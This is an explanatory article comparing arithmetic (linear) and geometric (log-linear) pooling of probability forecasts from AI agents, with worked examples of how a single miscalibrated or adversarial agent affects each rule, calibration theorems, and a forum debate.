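# Geometric and arithmetic averaging of beliefs among AI agents, and how each copes with one unreliable agent

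## Two ways to average beliefs, and how an agent can be wrong

Opinion pooling means combining several probability distributions for the same question into one. The problem is older than AI. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the examples of a panel of climate experts that must deliver a single report and a jury that must reach a single verdict. The problem now comes up in AI because developers often put one question to several large language models (LLMs), each with its own training, tools or documents, and need one answer back. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that a model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to how much weight the model deserves, since it may be miscalibrated, and an independent service that sells its forecasts may exaggerate its confidence to gain influence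 or money.

Two pooling rules are widely used. The linear pool takes the arithmetic mean of the agents' probabilities. The log-linear pool takes their geometric mean, then rescales the results to sum to one. Whether the log-linear pool is more robust than the linear pool when one agent is wrong depends on which of several senses of "wrong" and "robust" we use.

### Beliefs and log odds

In this literature, a belief is a probability distribution over a fixed set of possible answers. It assigns each answer a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to one. For a yes/no question, the probability p of one answer is enough, because the other answer has probability 1 − p. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they have no upper or lower limit. They are 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at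 99.9%. At 20%, 1% and 0.1%, they are about −1.4, −4.6 and −6.9.

Log odds are the natural unit for evidence because they turn Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new information, into addition. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have it as in people who don't. A patient's log odds of having the disease start at −6.9. A positive result adds ln 10, or 2.3, which raises the log odds to −4.6, a probability of about 1%.

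### The two formulas

Suppose n agents report beliefs p₁, …, pₙ, and the system gives them weights w₁, …, wₙ that are non-negative and add up to one. For each possible answer x, the linear pool is

L(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

and the log-linear pool is

G(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all the answers. Dividing by Z is necessary because geometric means of probabilities usually add up to less than one. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, illustrate this with three epidemiologists who put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights the linear pool is 50%. The geometric mean of the three "yes" probabilities is 0.438 and that of the three "no" probabilities is 0.458, which together make only 0.896. Rescaling brings "yes" to 49%.

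For a yes/no question there is a simpler way to see the log-linear pool. Divide G(yes) by G(no), so that Z cancels, and take logarithms:

G(yes)/G(no) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

ln[G/(1 − G)] = w₁ ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + … + wₙ ln[pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]

So the log odds of the log-linear pool are the weighted mean of the agents' log odds. Neyman observes that if all the agents started from the same prior, the pool is the belief that would be held by an agent whose evidence was the average of everyone's.

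The epidemiologists' two pools are one percentage point apart because none of the three is close to certain. The pools can differ much more when one agent is. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, take two agents with equal weights, one reporting 0.1% and the other 50%. The linear pool is about 25%. The log odds are −6.9 and 0, with a mean of about −3.45, so the log-linear pool is about 3%.

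Neyman and Roughgarden favour the log-linear pool's 3%, because a well-calibrated agent reports 0.1% only when it has very strong evidence, while a report of 50% carries no evidence either way. This argument holds only if the first agent's confidence is justified. If the 0.1% is baseless, the log-linear pool ends up much closer to the worse agent's report than to the other's. A single agent can even veto an outcome, since one report of exactly zero makes the log-linear pool zero, whatever the others report.

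Geometric averaging does not always favour the agent with the most extreme belief. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), a survey that covers both rules, notes that it tends to weaken an answer that only one agent favours, and warns about the veto in the same passage. With many possible answers, these are different effects. On a yes/no question, both apply to the same report, since 99.9% for "yes" is also 0.1% for "no", and the outcome depends on how confident the other agents are.

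The log-linear pool's result depends on how the possible answers are divided. In a weather example from *Opinion Pooling*, two forecasters both give "no rain" 50% but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. The log-linear pool puts "no rain" slightly above 50% if the answers are heavy, light and none, but at exactly 50% if they are just rain and none. The linear pool gives 50% both times. A system that uses the log-linear pool therefore has to fix the set of answers in advance. The weights given to copies of an agent also affect the result. According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), splitting an agent into identical copies changes neither pool, provided the copies divide the original's weight among them. If a system instead gives every participant the same weight, each extra copy increases that agent's influence.

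### Where the rules come from and what each one minimises

Elkin and Pettigrew trace the linear pool back to at least a 1961 paper by Stone. In 1986, Genest and Zidek published *Combining Probability Distributions*, a critical survey of work on combining expert opinions, with an annotated bibliography. Neither rule has since displaced the other. One attraction of the log-linear pool is external Bayesianity, which means that it gives the same result whether the agents update on shared evidence before pooling or the system updates on it afterwards.

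There is also a way to derive both rules from a single idea, which is to choose the pooled belief that lies as close as possible to all the reports. Closeness here means KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), defined for two distributions P and Q as

D(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It also changes when P and Q swap places. With P at 50% and Q at 0.1%, D(P‖Q) is 2.76 and D(Q‖P) is 0.69. The first value is larger because an outcome with a 50% probability under P has only a 0.1% probability under Q.

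*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* (Abbas, 2009) showed that the two pools correspond to these two directions. The linear pool L is the q that minimises the weighted average of D(pᵢ‖q), from the reports to the pool. The log-linear pool G minimises the weighted average of D(q‖pᵢ), from the pool to the reports. For the linear pool, the only part of the average that depends on q is −Σ L(x) ln q(x), which is smallest when q = L. For the log-linear pool, collecting the logarithms turns the average into D(q‖G) − ln Z. Since Z does not depend on q, the minimum is at q = G.

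This explains the behaviour in the example. Under the first criterion a pooled belief pays heavily for giving almost no probability to something that an agent considers likely, so it spreads out to cover everyone. Under the second it pays for putting probability where any agent has put almost none, so it retreats to the common ground. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) uses the terms "zero-avoiding" and "zero-forcing" for the two criteria. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare the linear pool to a logical OR and the log-linear pool to a logical AND. (Readers who go to the sources should check the formulas. Most authors call D(pᵢ‖q) the "forward" divergence, but some use that name for the other direction.)

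### Measuring how good a forecast is

An agent is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If it gives 10% to 200 separate events, about 20 of them should happen. An agent can be calibrated without knowing much. One that knows only how often it rains in a city, and reports that figure every day, is perfectly calibrated.

Expected calibration error measures how far forecasts depart from calibration. It sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the forecasts. Suppose a model makes 60 forecasts of 90%, of which 45 come true, and 40 forecasts of 60%, of which 24 come true. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The agent that always reports the average rainfall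 would score zero, which is why researchers rarely rely on this measure alone.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same 80% forecast scores 0.22 or 1.61. Log loss has no upper limit. A forecast that gives 0.1% to something that then happens scores 6.9, and one that gives it zero scores infinity. Under either measure, an agent minimises its expected loss by reporting what it believes.

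Here are the scores for the two pools of 0.1% and 50%:

| Pool | Probability | Brier score if it happens | Log loss if it happens | Brier score if not | Log loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | 0.56 | 1.38 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Log-linear | 3% | 0.94 | 3.48 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The log-linear pool scores slightly better than the linear pool when the confident agent is right and much worse when that agent is wrong. On average, it scores better on log loss if the event's true chance is below about 11%, and on the Brier score if it is below about 14%.

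### How an agent can be wrong

Miscalibration comes in three simple forms, which are easiest to describe in log odds. For example, an agent's evidence might support a probability of 80% on one question and 20% on another.

| Kind of agent | Error | Report in place of 80% | Report in place of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | doubles the log odds | 94% | 6% |
| Underconfident | halves the log odds | 67% | 33% |
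| Tilted towards "yes" | adds 1.1 to the log odds | 92% | 43% |

All three agents still have some useful information. The overconfident agent leans the right way on both questions, and anyone with a record of its past forecasts could correct it by halving its log odds.

An uninformative agent's observations are equally likely whichever answer is true, so no correction can extract information from them. If the agent recognises this and reports the base rate, it only dilutes the average. If it is self-confident, it might report 95% for one answer or the other more or less at random. On evenly balanced questions it would be right half the time, which is a calibration gap of 45 percentage points.

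An adversarial agent chooses its reports for their effect on the group. Luo and colleagues worry about services that exaggerate to gain influence but have no particular interest in making the group wrong. These services fall somewhere between adversarial and ordinary overconfident agents. A single bad forecast of 99% doesn't show which kind of agent made it, but an overconfident agent makes the same reports whatever the pooling rule, whereas an adversary who knows the rule can pick the report that does the most damage under it. Feeding one fixed set of bad reports into both pools is therefore a fair test of how they handle miscalibration, but a weak test of how they handle an adversary.

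### Pooling once and pooling repeatedly

In the simplest arrangement, each agent sends its belief to a central unit, called a fusion centre, which pools the beliefs once. Agents can instead form a network without a centre and repeatedly exchange beliefs with their neighbours. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*, analyse a standard version of this network with two steps per round. Each agent first updates its own belief by Bayes' rule on a new private observation. It then replaces that belief with a linear or log-linear pool of the updated beliefs in its neighbourhood.

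When a centre pools beliefs once, an unreliable agent's influence is the weight the operator gave it, and its bad report affects only that question. In a network, the report enters the neighbours' beliefs, then those of the neighbours' neighbours, and some of it returns to the sender in later rounds. In the long run, the damage depends on the agent's centrality, which is its eventual share of influence under repeated averaging. But over those rounds the honest agents also keep receiving new observations, which can outweigh the error.

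### Four meanings of "robust"

A system that ignores all its agents and always answers 50% is unaffected by a bad agent, but it also loses the good agents' information. It is more useful to ask how much of that information a system keeps, and researchers have made this question precise in four ways.

For a single forecast, robustness can mean that there is a limit to how far one agent can move the pooled probability, whatever it reports.

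Over many forecasts, coping with an unreliable agent can mean that the pool stays calibrated. The pool has to be compared with the same pool minus the bad agent, because pooling can spoil calibration even when every agent is reliable. Neyman describes a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Two agents each see a different flip land heads, so each should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The arithmetic and geometric pools both return 2/3 as well, although the two flips together justify 3/4.

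The other two meanings apply when agents exchange beliefs repeatedly, and one concerns learning speed. In the networks that Kayaalp and colleagues study, belief in a false answer shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−ρt) after t observations, where ρ is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the belief falls to about 0.7% after 50 observations. If an uninformative agent halves the rate, the belief is still about 8% at that point.

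The last meaning is whether the group's belief in the correct answer eventually approaches 100%. An uninformative agent may only delay this, but an adversary that supplies false evidence every round may prevent it and can even make the honest agents nearly certain of a wrong answer.

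## What one wrong report does to a single pooled probability

When a centre pools beliefs once, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much harm one agent can do. Throughout this section, the agents have equal weights and, unless stated otherwise, the question is yes/no.

### The limits on one agent's influence

In a group of n agents, an agent that reports p adds p/n to the linear pool. Since p lies between 0 and 1, changing one agent's report can move the pool by at most 1/n, whatever the others report. In a group of ten, that is ten percentage points.

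In the log-linear pool, the agent adds its log odds divided by n to the pooled log odds. Log odds have no limit, so neither does this contribution. In a group of ten, an agent that switches from 50% to 1% lowers the pooled log odds by 0.46. Switching to one in a million lowers them by 1.4, and switching to 10⁻²⁰ by 4.6.

The linear pool is not always the safer rule, because the effect of a shift in log odds depends on where the pool starts. A small shift of δ changes a pooled probability P by about P(1 − P)δ. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.02 at 98%. The same shift of 0.46 lowers a pool from 50% to 39%, but from 98% only to 97%. In the linear pool, one agent's switch from 50% to 1% lowers the pooled probability by 4.9 points in both cases.

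### Ten agents, one of them wrong

Suppose the true answer is yes and nine of ten agents say 99%. The result depends on the tenth agent as follows:

| Tenth agent's report | Linear pool | Log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 89.2% | 97.5% |
| one in a million | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 89.1% | 38% |

An agent that knows nothing and reports 50% lowers the linear pool by almost five percentage points and the log-linear pool by less than one. An agent that reports 1% is as confident as the others but in the wrong direction. Its log odds of −4.6 cancel those of one other agent, so the log-linear pool has log odds of 0.8 × 4.6, which is a probability of 97.5%.

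By this point the linear pool can fall almost no further, since even a report of zero would leave it at 89.1%. The log-linear pool keeps falling as the tenth report approaches zero. The two pools are equal when that report is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, and below that the linear pool is closer to the truth.

Now suppose the nine agents report only 60% and the tenth reports 1%. The linear pool is 54.1%, but the log-linear pool is 47.6%, which now favours the wrong answer. The nine agents' log odds are 0.41 each and total about 3.6, so adding the tenth agent's −4.6 makes the sum negative.

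The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence. The log-linear pool does worse than the linear pool when the wrong report is below the value in the middle column, and it favours the wrong answer when that report is below the value in the last column.

| What the nine say | Log-linear pool is the worse of the two below | Log-linear pool favours "no" below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 2.5% |
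| 80% | 6% | 1 in 260,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1 in 390 million |
| 95% | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 320 billion |
| 99% | 1 in 690 million | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁷ |

Log-linear pooling is less affected than linear pooling by a moderately wrong agent when the other agents are confident, but more affected when they are unsure or the error is extreme. A fairly small change in the others' confidence can reverse the comparison. A wrong report of 1% does more damage to the log-linear pool if the others report 80%, but more to the linear pool if they report 90%.

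The choice also depends on how the system uses the pooled probability. If it acts on whichever answer is likelier, the linear pool gets the question right in all these examples whatever the tenth agent reports, because even nine agents at 60% guarantee a pooled probability of at least 54%. The log-linear pool's advantage in the 99% case matters when the system's actions depend on how high the probability is, for example when it places bets or takes a risky step only above 95%.

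This assumes that the nine agents are right. If they share a mistake, perhaps because they share training data, and the tenth agent's 1% is the good forecast, the log-linear pool's resistance to that agent makes its forecast worse. It gives 97.5% to something false, for a log loss of 3.7, while the linear pool gives 89.2%, for a log loss of 2.2.

### Exaggeration as self-given weight

Suppose an agent in a log-linear pool has weight w and honest log odds ℓ, but multiplies its log odds by c before reporting. It adds w × cℓ to the pooled log odds, the same amount it would add if it reported honestly with weight cw. Doubling its log odds therefore has the same effect as doubling its weight. The other agents' contributions don't shrink, so this is equivalent to adding a second honest copy of the agent at its original weight.

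Nine agents again report 60%, and a tenth honestly believes 20%. If the tenth reports 20%, the linear pool is 56.0% and the log-linear pool is 55.6%. If it instead multiplies its log odds by five, it reports about 0.1%, which lowers the linear pool to 54.0% and the log-linear pool to 41.9%. The linear pool could hardly have dropped further, because one of n agents with an honest belief of p can lower it by at most p/n, or raise it by at most (1 − p)/n, by misreporting.

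Agents that are already confident have the least to gain from exaggerating under linear pooling. In a group of ten, an agent that moves from 99% to 99.9999% adds a tenth of a percentage point to the linear pool, but triples its weight in the log-linear pool. The centre would also struggle to detect the exaggeration, since an agent justified in reporting 99% is wrong on only about one question in a hundred.

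An agent's motive doesn't change how its report affects the pooled probability. Overconfidence gives a model extra weight and underconfidence reduces its weight, even when neither is deliberate. But Luo and colleagues worry that forecast sellers would exaggerate to gain influence, and the incentive to do so is much stronger if the buyer uses log-linear pooling. Clipping, which replaces any report beyond some limit with the limit itself, caps what sellers can gain.

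### The veto

In the extreme case, an agent using log-linear pooling can veto an outcome by reporting a probability of exactly zero. The pooled probability is then zero however small the agent's positive weight, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. In the linear pool, a zero removes only that agent's share. If one agent gives zero to "yes" and another gives zero to "no", the log-linear pool is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

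Razafindralambo and colleagues call this behaviour "pessimistic (and even dictatorial)". *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* similarly calls the linear pool a random dictatorship. Drawing an answer from the linear pool is equivalent to picking one agent at random, in proportion to its weight, and drawing from that agent's belief. Both descriptions are fair. A system that draws its answers from a linear pool of ten equally weighted agents will follow the bad agent one time in ten. Under log-linear pooling, the bad agent has to report a probability close to zero to control the answer, but then it controls the answer every time.

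When there are more than two possible answers, an agent that can veto answers can also choose the result by vetoing all but one. Suppose nine agents each give 49.5% to A, 49.5% to B and 1% to C, and the tenth gives zero to A and B and 100% to C. The log-linear pool gives C 100%, while the linear pool gives it 10.9%.

Exact zeros are rare when the agents are neural networks, because the usual final step of a classifier or language model (the softmax function) gives every option some probability. But a near-zero can still nearly rule out an option in the log-linear pool. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, sees nothing, and gives it 0.04% and the other two beds 49.98% each. A second expert does the same with bed 2. Together, the two searches make bed 3 the obvious place, but the linear pool gives it only 49.98%, while the log-linear pool gives it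 94.6%.

Neyman uses the example to show that log-linear pooling gives heavy weight to low probabilities. That weight is harmful when one of them is a mistake. If the first expert searched carelessly and the monster is under bed 1 after all, log-linear pooling assigned that bed 2.7%, compared with 25% for linear pooling.

An experiment on combining language models may show the same weakness. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) compared ways of merging several models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Two simple baseline methods worked well overall when the researchers averaged the probabilities, but failed "catastrophically" in some cases when they multiplied them. We would expect this if a baseline sometimes gave a good token almost no probability for purely technical reasons. A low probability hurts a token more here than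 in the log-linear pool, though, because the researchers multiplied the probabilities without taking a root, which gave each model a weight of 1 instead of 1/n.

Designers sometimes want a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* counts the lack of one as a disadvantage of the linear pool. In its framework, an agent's probabilities express which outcomes it favours and tends to bring about, so a zero means something closer to "never do this" than to "this is false". Log-linear pooling lets each member rule out outcomes it "absolutely" detests, whereas under linear pooling the group may still pursue them if the other members are in favour. The paper's theorems assume that every agent gives every outcome a nonzero probability, so they cover only near-vetoes. A veto is useful if the objector is a safety check, but it would also let a hostile member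 block the safe option.

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) used the near-veto successfully in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. They worked on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Their language model can make an early mistake and then continue from it with great confidence, so a wrong answer may get a high probability. To catch these errors, they rotated and reflected the puzzle, permuted its colours and shuffled the examples. They then had the same model score each candidate answer in every version, and multiplied the scores. A wrong answer that looks convincing in one version often looks unlikely in another, and one low score is enough to rule it out.

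This almost always improved the ranking of the correct answer, and the full system solved 71.6% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. The "agents" are one model's views of a single puzzle, and none is adversarial. The method works only if every view gives the right answer a reasonably high probability, which is a much safer assumption here than in a group with an unreliable member.

### The forum debate over the geometric mean of odds

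Forecasters have argued about the two rules on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where the log-linear pool is usually called the "geometric mean of odds". *Aggregating forecasts*, a LessWrong discussion, gives external Bayesianity as a theoretical reason to prefer it and a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues as an empirical one. Neyman cites the same study as evidence that log-linear pooling typically beats linear pooling on real-world data.

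Supporters of geometric pooling also object that the linear pool discards most of the evidence behind a trustworthy forecaster's extreme report. The linear pool of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and so is the linear pool of 10% and one in a trillion.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post by Alex Mennen, argues for the linear pool instead. It notes, as the start of this section did, that an unreliable source can have an arbitrarily large effect on an average of log odds. It also disputes that an extreme probability must rest on strong evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Only the second expert claims to know something remarkable, but the first expert's probability for that sequence is more extreme. The linear pool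 gives the sequence 5%, and the log-linear pool about 0.03%.

The post's other main objection is that averaging log odds can lead to very bad decisions when the stakes are large, because expected costs and benefits are proportional to probabilities, not to log odds. Suppose a company can pay $20,000 to prevent a possible loss of $1 million. One adviser puts the chance of the loss at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, so the expected loss is $50,500 and the company should pay. The log-linear pool is about 1%, so the expected loss is about $10,000 and the company should not pay. If the second adviser had said one in a billion, the linear pool would still be 5%, but the expected loss under the log-linear pool would fall to about $11. Not paying on that basis looks reckless if there is a real chance that the first adviser is right.

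The reply is that the stakes should not affect the estimate. A pooled probability is supposed to be the best available guess, so if that guess is 1%, the company should use it for large decisions as well as small ones. The right estimate depends on how the advisers arrived at their numbers. If one of them has the right model, the other's report adds nothing, and the company has no idea which is which, then 5.05% is exactly correct. If both are calibrated and one has seen more evidence, the more extreme report probably comes from the better-informed adviser and should get more weight.

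A commenter on Mennen's post built a simulation of the second situation. The probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, and each expert sees it at a random moment. Experts who look later know more, and their forecasts are more extreme on average. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and Mennen accepted that it did so for good reasons. But every expert in the simulation is calibrated, so the results don't show how either method performs when one member's extreme forecasts are baseless.

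The empirical evidence has a similar limitation. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, AlexMennen argued that averaging log odds always gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities, and that it did well in the published data because those forecasters were underconfident. The first claim is true when every report is on the same side of 50%, but not in general. With nine agents at 60% and one at 1%, the log-linear pool of 47.6% is closer to 50% than the linear pool of 54.1%. The explanation is still plausible for crowds that mostly agree. In a later comment, AlexMennen cited the apparently good empirical record of log-odds averaging as the reason for withdrawing an earlier description of it as "senseless".

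AlexMennen also argued that external Bayesianity counts against the log-linear pool. If new evidence arrives that one expert considered twice as likely as another did, the first expert has earned some credibility. A linear pool can reflect this by doubling that expert's weight relative to the other's, which gives a correct Bayesian update. The log-linear pool has external Bayesianity only if the weights stay fixed, so an agent that is repeatedly surprised by events keeps its full influence. A system could adjust the weights anyway, but it would then lose external Bayesianity, which was supposed to be a reason to use the log-linear pool.

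Another comment on Mennen's post gives a lottery example. Nine people say that the chance of winning is one in 100 million, and a tenth person says it is one in ten. The linear pool is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The log-linear pool is about one in 20 million. Log-linear pooling handles this case of nine confident agents and one moderately wrong one far better than linear pooling does.

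A reply applied the same numbers to the question of whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people base their estimates on the sequence's length and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The linear pool's 1% is now too low, but the log-linear pool's one in 20 million is absurd. The ten reports are the same in both examples, so no pooling rule that uses only the reports can get both right.

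## What is proved about calibration and worst-case loss

Some theorems about pooling beliefs once rely only on algebra, so they hold for any set of reports, including a hostile agent's. Others assume that every agent is calibrated, so their conclusions can fail if even one agent is not.

### Evidence that everyone receives

The log-linear pool is externally Bayesian, so a new fact that all the agents learn has the same effect before pooling as after it. The proof takes one line. Bayes' rule multiplies an agent's probability for each answer x by ℓ(x), the probability of the new fact if x is true, and rescales. The log-linear pool of the updated beliefs is therefore proportional to

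[p₁(x)ℓ(x)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ(x)ℓ(x)]^wₙ = p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ × ℓ(x)

which is also the result of updating the pool. This works only because the weights add up to one, as *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out. If they added up to two, pooling after the update would count the new fact twice.

The linear pool lacks this property. Suppose two agents report an 80% and a 20% chance that the answer is yes, then learn a fact that is four times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. If their reports are pooled before the update, both methods give 50%, which the update raises to 80%. If the agents update first, they report 94% and 50%. The log-linear pool of those reports is again 80%, but the linear pool is 72%.

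External Bayesianity still holds when one agent is unreliable, because the proof makes no assumption about where the reports came from. In a group of ten, a wrong report of 1% lowers the pooled log odds of the true answer by 0.46. Shared evidence that is 1.6 times as likely under the true answer as under the false one is enough to offset this, but the report still lowers the total by 0.46 however much shared evidence arrives.

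### Evidence that only one agent has

*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) examines pooling when agents have private evidence. It calls a pool Bayes-compatible if it agrees with what a Bayesian would conclude from learning the agents' opinions. When the agents share a prior, linear pooling cannot be Bayes-compatible except in trivial cases, while geometric pooling can.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, explain the central case with coin tosses. Two agents share a prior over every possible sequence, and each sees different tosses. An agent's new belief, up to rescaling, equals the prior for sequences that fit its evidence and zero for the rest. The geometric mean of the two beliefs equals the prior for sequences that fit both agents' evidence and zero for the rest. After rescaling, this equals the belief of someone who saw all the tosses.

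In their example, there are two tosses. Agent A sees that the first is heads and agent B sees that the second is tails, so the sequence must be heads then tails (HT):

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Agent A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Linear pool | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Log-linear pool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result holds only if the agents share a prior, their evidence rules sequences out completely, and their reports cover every full sequence. Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that it gives geometric pooling much support. Pooling with the harmonic mean has the same property. If the priors differ, the log-linear pool averages them too, which may not suit an agent that wants only the other's evidence. An agent that can report a probability for every sequence could more easily report what it observed.

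The result also depends on the veto. Suppose agent B misreads the second toss as heads. It then gives HH 2/3, TH 1/3 and the true sequence zero, so the log-linear pool gives HH 100% and the true sequence zero. The linear pool still gives the true sequence 1/6. The theorem still holds because the log-linear pool correctly combines the evidence the agents think they have, but part of that evidence is false.

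The agents might instead report beliefs about the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the log-linear pool then matches the result of updating the shared prior on the average of the agents' data. If one agent saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 30 heads in a different 100, the pool is the belief justified by 50 heads in 100 tosses. The full data are 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool is centered on the right value but is less certain than it should be. The linear pool has two peaks, one near 70% and one near 30%, although the combined data make a bias near 50% most likely.

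This theorem is algebraic too, so it still applies when the data are fake. Suppose the second agent reports the belief justified by 3,000 heads in 10,000 tosses that never took place. The log-linear pool then matches the belief justified by 1,535 heads in 5,050 tosses, which is 30.4%, and the honest agent's evidence has almost no effect. The linear pool still puts about half its probability near 70%.

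### Merging answers

An algebraic advantage of the linear pool is that its result doesn't depend on how the answers are divided, as the earlier weather example illustrated. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a stronger classical result. With more than two answers, linear pooling is the only rule that keeps any belief all the agents share and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the agents' probabilities for that event.

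The log-linear pool can change the probability of an event even when all the agents agree on it, which gives a hostile agent another way to move the result. Suppose an honest agent gives heavy rain 25%, light rain 25% and no rain 50%, and a second agent gives heavy rain 50%, light rain 0% and no rain 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool leaves "no rain" at 50%, but the log-linear pool raises it to 58.6%.

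### Why averaging calibrated forecasts gives timid ones

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average is underconfident, with probabilities too close to the base rate.

For example, suppose a yes/no question has a 50% prior probability of yes, and two agents each have an independent piece of evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. Each agent reports 80% or 20%, and both are calibrated. When both report 80%, the odds of yes are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the answer is yes 94% of the time, but the linear pool gives 80%.

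A linear pool of calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated whenever the agents' forecasts differ. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with Y equals the forecast's own variance, so the covariance of the linear pool with Y is the weighted average of the agents' variances. The pool's own variance is smaller than that average when the agents differ, because some of their variation cancels out. A straight line fitted to the outcomes against the pooled forecasts therefore has a slope greater than one, which means the pooled forecasts should have been more extreme.

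The log-linear pool doesn't guarantee calibration either. In the same example, it gives 80% when both agents report 80%. Satopää proves in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that a rule whose result is always strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they disagree cannot use all the information in calibrated forecasts, at least if the forecasters' information is finite. This result applies to the log-linear pool on yes/no questions. It doesn't contradict Baccelli and Stewart, because with more than two answers the log-linear pool can give a probability outside the range of the reports, as it did when it turned two reports of 1/3 into certainty.

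Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem assumes that every agent is calibrated, and this matters a great deal for the choice between the pools. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out which situations make each rule exactly right. The table applies three of their results to reports of 30% and 80%, with a starting probability of 50%:

| How the reports arose | Exactly right rule | Result |
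|---|---|---|
| One agent has the right model, and it could equally be either | Linear pool | 55% |
| Independent evidence, but both agents double their log odds | Log-linear pool | 57% |
| Independent evidence, honestly reported | Multiply the odds | 63% |

In the first row, an agent's forecasts are calibrated only when it has the right model, so the agents can't both be calibrated. This also follows from Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, which implies that if the linear pool of differing forecasts is exactly right, at least one agent must be miscalibrated.

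Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as temperature. Part of their result holds whatever the agents report, calibrated or not. They measure overconfidence by where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions, since outcomes land in the tails too often when forecasts are too narrow. The linear pool is never more overconfident than its most overconfident member. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps to explain why linear pooling works well in practice, where forecasts are often too narrow.

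### Extremizing

When a pooled probability is too close to 50%, the usual remedy is extremizing, which moves it further away. The simplest method multiplies the mean log odds by a factor γ greater than one. In the example with two 80% forecasts, γ = 2 gives the correct 94%. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies, by Satopää and colleagues and by Baron and colleagues, in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

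The right factor γ depends on how much the agents' evidence overlaps. If they all saw the same evidence and reported it honestly, γ should be 1. If n agents have independent evidence and the starting probability is 50%, γ should be n. If those n agents also exaggerate their log odds by a factor of k, γ should be n/k. If the agents exaggerate by different amounts, each one's log odds should be divided by its own exaggeration factor.

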